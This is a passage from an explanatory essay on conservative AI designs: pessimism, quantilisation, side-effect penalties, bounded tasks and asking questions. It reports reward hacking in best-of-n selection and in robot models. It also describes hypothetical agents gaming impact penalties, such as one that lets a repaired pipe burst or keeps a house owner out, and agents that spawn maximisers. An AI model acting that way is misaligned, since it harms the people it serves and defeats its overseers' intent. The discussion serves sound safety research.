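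| | Value under hypothesis 1 | Value under hypothesis 2 | Worst case | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 20 | −5 | −5 | 7.5 |
| Plan Y | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |

A worst-case agent chooses Y. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, Y yields 2 less than X on average, and if hypothesis 1 is true, it yields 14 less. An agent that maximised the average would choose X whenever it gave hypothesis 1 a probability above 42%. The worst-case agent ignores probabilities, so it would still choose Y at 99%, where Y yields almost 14 less than X on average.

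The main objection is that a pessimistic agent can be paralysed. If we add a third hypothesis, however unlikely, under which Y is worth −1, and doing nothing is always worth 0, the agent now does nothing. A varied enough list of hypotheses will contain a disaster for every plan. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this in their model. If the agent might destroy features not covered by its objective for almost no benefit, a person can guarantee no better than zero gain, by switching the agent off at once. They therefore go on to assume that the agent doesn't waste resources. Doing nothing may not be safe either, if the agent is already running a power grid. The pessimistic agent in the treasure example avoided paralysis because it could see what the gold was worth.

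A milder form of pessimism lowers a plan's score in proportion to how unfamiliar the plan is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to *best-of-n* selection, in which a language model writes $n$ responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The reward model is reliable only on typical responses, so the method subtracts a penalty from the scores of atypical ones. The paper tests the method on mathematics and reasoning problems. The penalty can help only if the responses that exploit the reward model look unusual, and it may also lower the score of a brilliant answer that looks unusual.

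### Sampling from the good actions instead of taking the best

*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, limits optimisation without looking for the worst case. It requires a *base distribution* over actions that people consider acceptably safe, such as the actions a competent person might take. The agent ranks these actions by its objective and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, weighted by the base distribution. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

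Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the cost of action $a$ that the objective leaves out. Restricting the choice to the top fraction makes each remaining action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. Multiplying by the costs and adding them up gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

With $q = 0.01$ and a base cost of 0.0005, the expected hidden cost is at most 0.05. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely actions, of which 50 have a hidden cost of 1. The top 1% contains 1,000 actions, so even if all 50 harmful ones are among them, the agent picks one only 5% of the time. A maximiser picks a harmful action every time if that action has the highest score.

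According to the forum post *when to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on hidden costs achieves a higher expected score. However, the guarantee holds only if hidden effects are always costs. Suppose the base distribution covers 100 equally likely actions, of which one has a hidden benefit of 100, another has a hidden cost of 100, and the rest have neither. Its average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful action has the highest score, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ always chooses it, and the average becomes −100. When hidden gains and losses can both be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. This may well be the case for an agent whose actions could affect the distant future.

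Taylor and colleagues see the choice of base distribution as the main problem. The distribution has to be safe on average, but a random action from its top 1% also has to be good enough to do the task. If the town used the habits of human contractors as its base, the agent would never choose a brittle resin that no contractor uses. But if contractors clamp 2% of pipes, and clamps score best because they are cheap, then the top 1% is all clamps. Quantilisation protects against harm that is much rarer than $q$ in the base distribution, but not against common human shortcuts.

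A second weakness, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) mentions, is that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. If an agent quantilises each of two steps with $q = 0.01$, a harmful pair of actions can become 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. If the harm under the base distribution is 0.0005, the upper limit on harm is then 5, which is too high to be useful. The forum post *quantilal control for finite mdps* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that runs in reasonable time. However, it assumes that the hidden harms of different steps are independent, which would be false if harm built up from several steps that each looked innocent.

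Experiments have tested related ideas more than quantilisation itself. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an early theoretical version, in which an agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with high observed rewards, and stays there. Its loss is small if few states show false rewards. Best-of-n selection is limited in a similar way to a quantiliser, because it can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as it is under the base model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless shows that, for a broad class of such methods, the true reward inevitably rises at first and then falls as selection becomes stronger. The paper proposes hedging by tuning the strength of selection to avoid the decline, and this worked in its experiments. Finding the right strength presumably requires some measurements of the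 true reward.

Results for robots were less encouraging. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines models that turn images and instructions into movements. It compares taking the highest-scoring of 75 candidate actions with choosing among them at random, weighted towards high scores, in 60 cases with ten repetitions each. Favouring high scores very strongly led to the choice of actions whose scores were too high, while favouring them only very weakly discarded useful information. No single setting was best on both of the paper's measures under every type of scoring error, so the benefit was modest.

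### Penalising side effects

An agent can also get a lower score for changing things that its task doesn't require it to change. Taylor and colleagues describe a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein that compares the world under the agent's policy with the world under a *null policy*, such as doing nothing. The agent's score becomes

$$\text{task reward} - \lambda \times \text{difference from the null policy},$$

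where the difference is measured on a few important features. Later measures look at what remains possible. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains, *relative reachability* penalises actions that make desirable states harder to reach. *Attainable utility preservation* penalises actions that substantially change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.

An impact penalty also penalises useful results, because they change the world too. Taylor and colleagues describe an agent that builds a house for someone. Suppose the finished house earns a reward of 10, the building work has an impact of 1, the effects of someone living there have an impact of 5, and impact is penalised with weight $\lambda$. The agent scores $10 - 6\lambda$ if the owner moves in and $10 - \lambda$ if it keeps the owner out. Keeping the owner out scores higher for every positive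 $\lambda$, and once $\lambda$ exceeds 10, building nothing scores highest. Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting whatever completing the task causes, but that would also exempt the collapse of a badly designed house.

The choice of baseline changes which agents look safe. In a small grid world in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the expected value without an agent is 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the present state and 3.7 from improvements that people would later make. An agent that froze everything would have no impact measured against the present state, but it would destroy almost half of the value. Using a world without the agent as the baseline avoids this, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. If the town's agent saves a pipe that would have burst, the intact pipe counts as a difference from the baseline for as long as it lasts. The agent could then reduce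 its penalty by letting the pipe burst after it has collected the reward for the repair.

A penalty also covers only changes that someone measures or that the agent's model represents. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy relies on the agent being able to protect a large and unknown set of features, which they acknowledge is hard to achieve.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a narrower penalty on language-model agents that ask one another for favours. Some favours were traps that could harm an absent team's work. Penalising this harm reduced the share of traps that caused it from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours that agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic checks that reported errors caused by earlier actions seemed to help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so. Both tests were easier than penalising side effects that nobody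 has thought of, because the researchers knew whom the agents might harm.

Someone also has to set $\lambda$. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts during use, and guarantees a limit on the rate of violations. This adjustment presumably depends on feedback about violations, so it would help little with harm that appears fifteen years later.

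### Bounded tasks

A designer could give the agent a limited goal, such as making 1,000 paperclips instead of as many as possible. Taylor and colleagues point out that this doesn't necessarily limit the agent's effort. An agent that is 99.9% sure it has made 1,000 can still raise the probability that it has met the goal by counting them again, testing its sensors and acquiring more resources to do both.

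Accepting any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success removes that incentive, but it doesn't make the agent prefer a modest plan. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. The agent might also build another agent that maximises. MIRI suggests that a quantiliser could avoid this if its base distribution gives very low probability to handing the task to a maximiser.

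A cap on the score helps more clearly when honest work is enough to reach it. In a comment on *when to use quantilization*, a reader considers teachers whose pay depends on test scores. If the bonus depends on reaching a pass mark rather than on every point, a good teacher who cares about real learning and expects to pass has no reason to teach to the test, though a bad teacher still does.

Putting a time limit on a task gives the agent less reason to gather resources for the distant future, but it also leaves out late results such as the town's bursts. Short tasks therefore work best when the agent's actions have few lasting effects, or when someone can assign a value to those effects before the task ends.

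### Stopping to ask

An agent could ask which hypothesis is true before choosing between X and Y, instead of always choosing the cautious plan. It can then take X under hypothesis 1 and Y under hypothesis 2. If the hypotheses are equally likely, this is worth 12.5 on average, compared with 7.5 for the better plan without asking. The agent should ask if asking reduces the 12.5 by less than 5.

An agent has to notice that it doesn't know something before it can ask about it. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about a network that seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. All the photographs of Soviet tanks had been taken in sunshine and all those of American tanks under cloud, so the network had learned to recognise brightness. A learner that considered both tank type and brightness as hypotheses would notice that they classify an American tank in sunshine differently, and would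 ask for a label, which would rule out brightness.

The method fails if the right hypothesis isn't among those the agent considers. All of its hypotheses may give the same wrong answer, so the agent won't ask. Taylor and colleagues describe an agent that becomes confident that people value only the sensation of pleasure, and so tries to put as many of them as possible on opiates. Most theoretical guarantees for learners that ask questions also assume a very simple set of hypotheses, or that new cases resemble old ones. An agent that changes its environment can easily violate the second assumption. If an agent considers a very rich set of hypotheses, some of them will disagree about almost everything, so it will ask so often that it gets little done.

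In the town, an agent using this method would at least stop and ask before using the brittle resin. It would keep both "a firm bond means a long life" and "a firm bond means a long life for ordinary resin", because they fit the old records equally well but have different implications for a new material. But nobody in the town could answer the agent's question until a fifteen-year trial of the resin was over.
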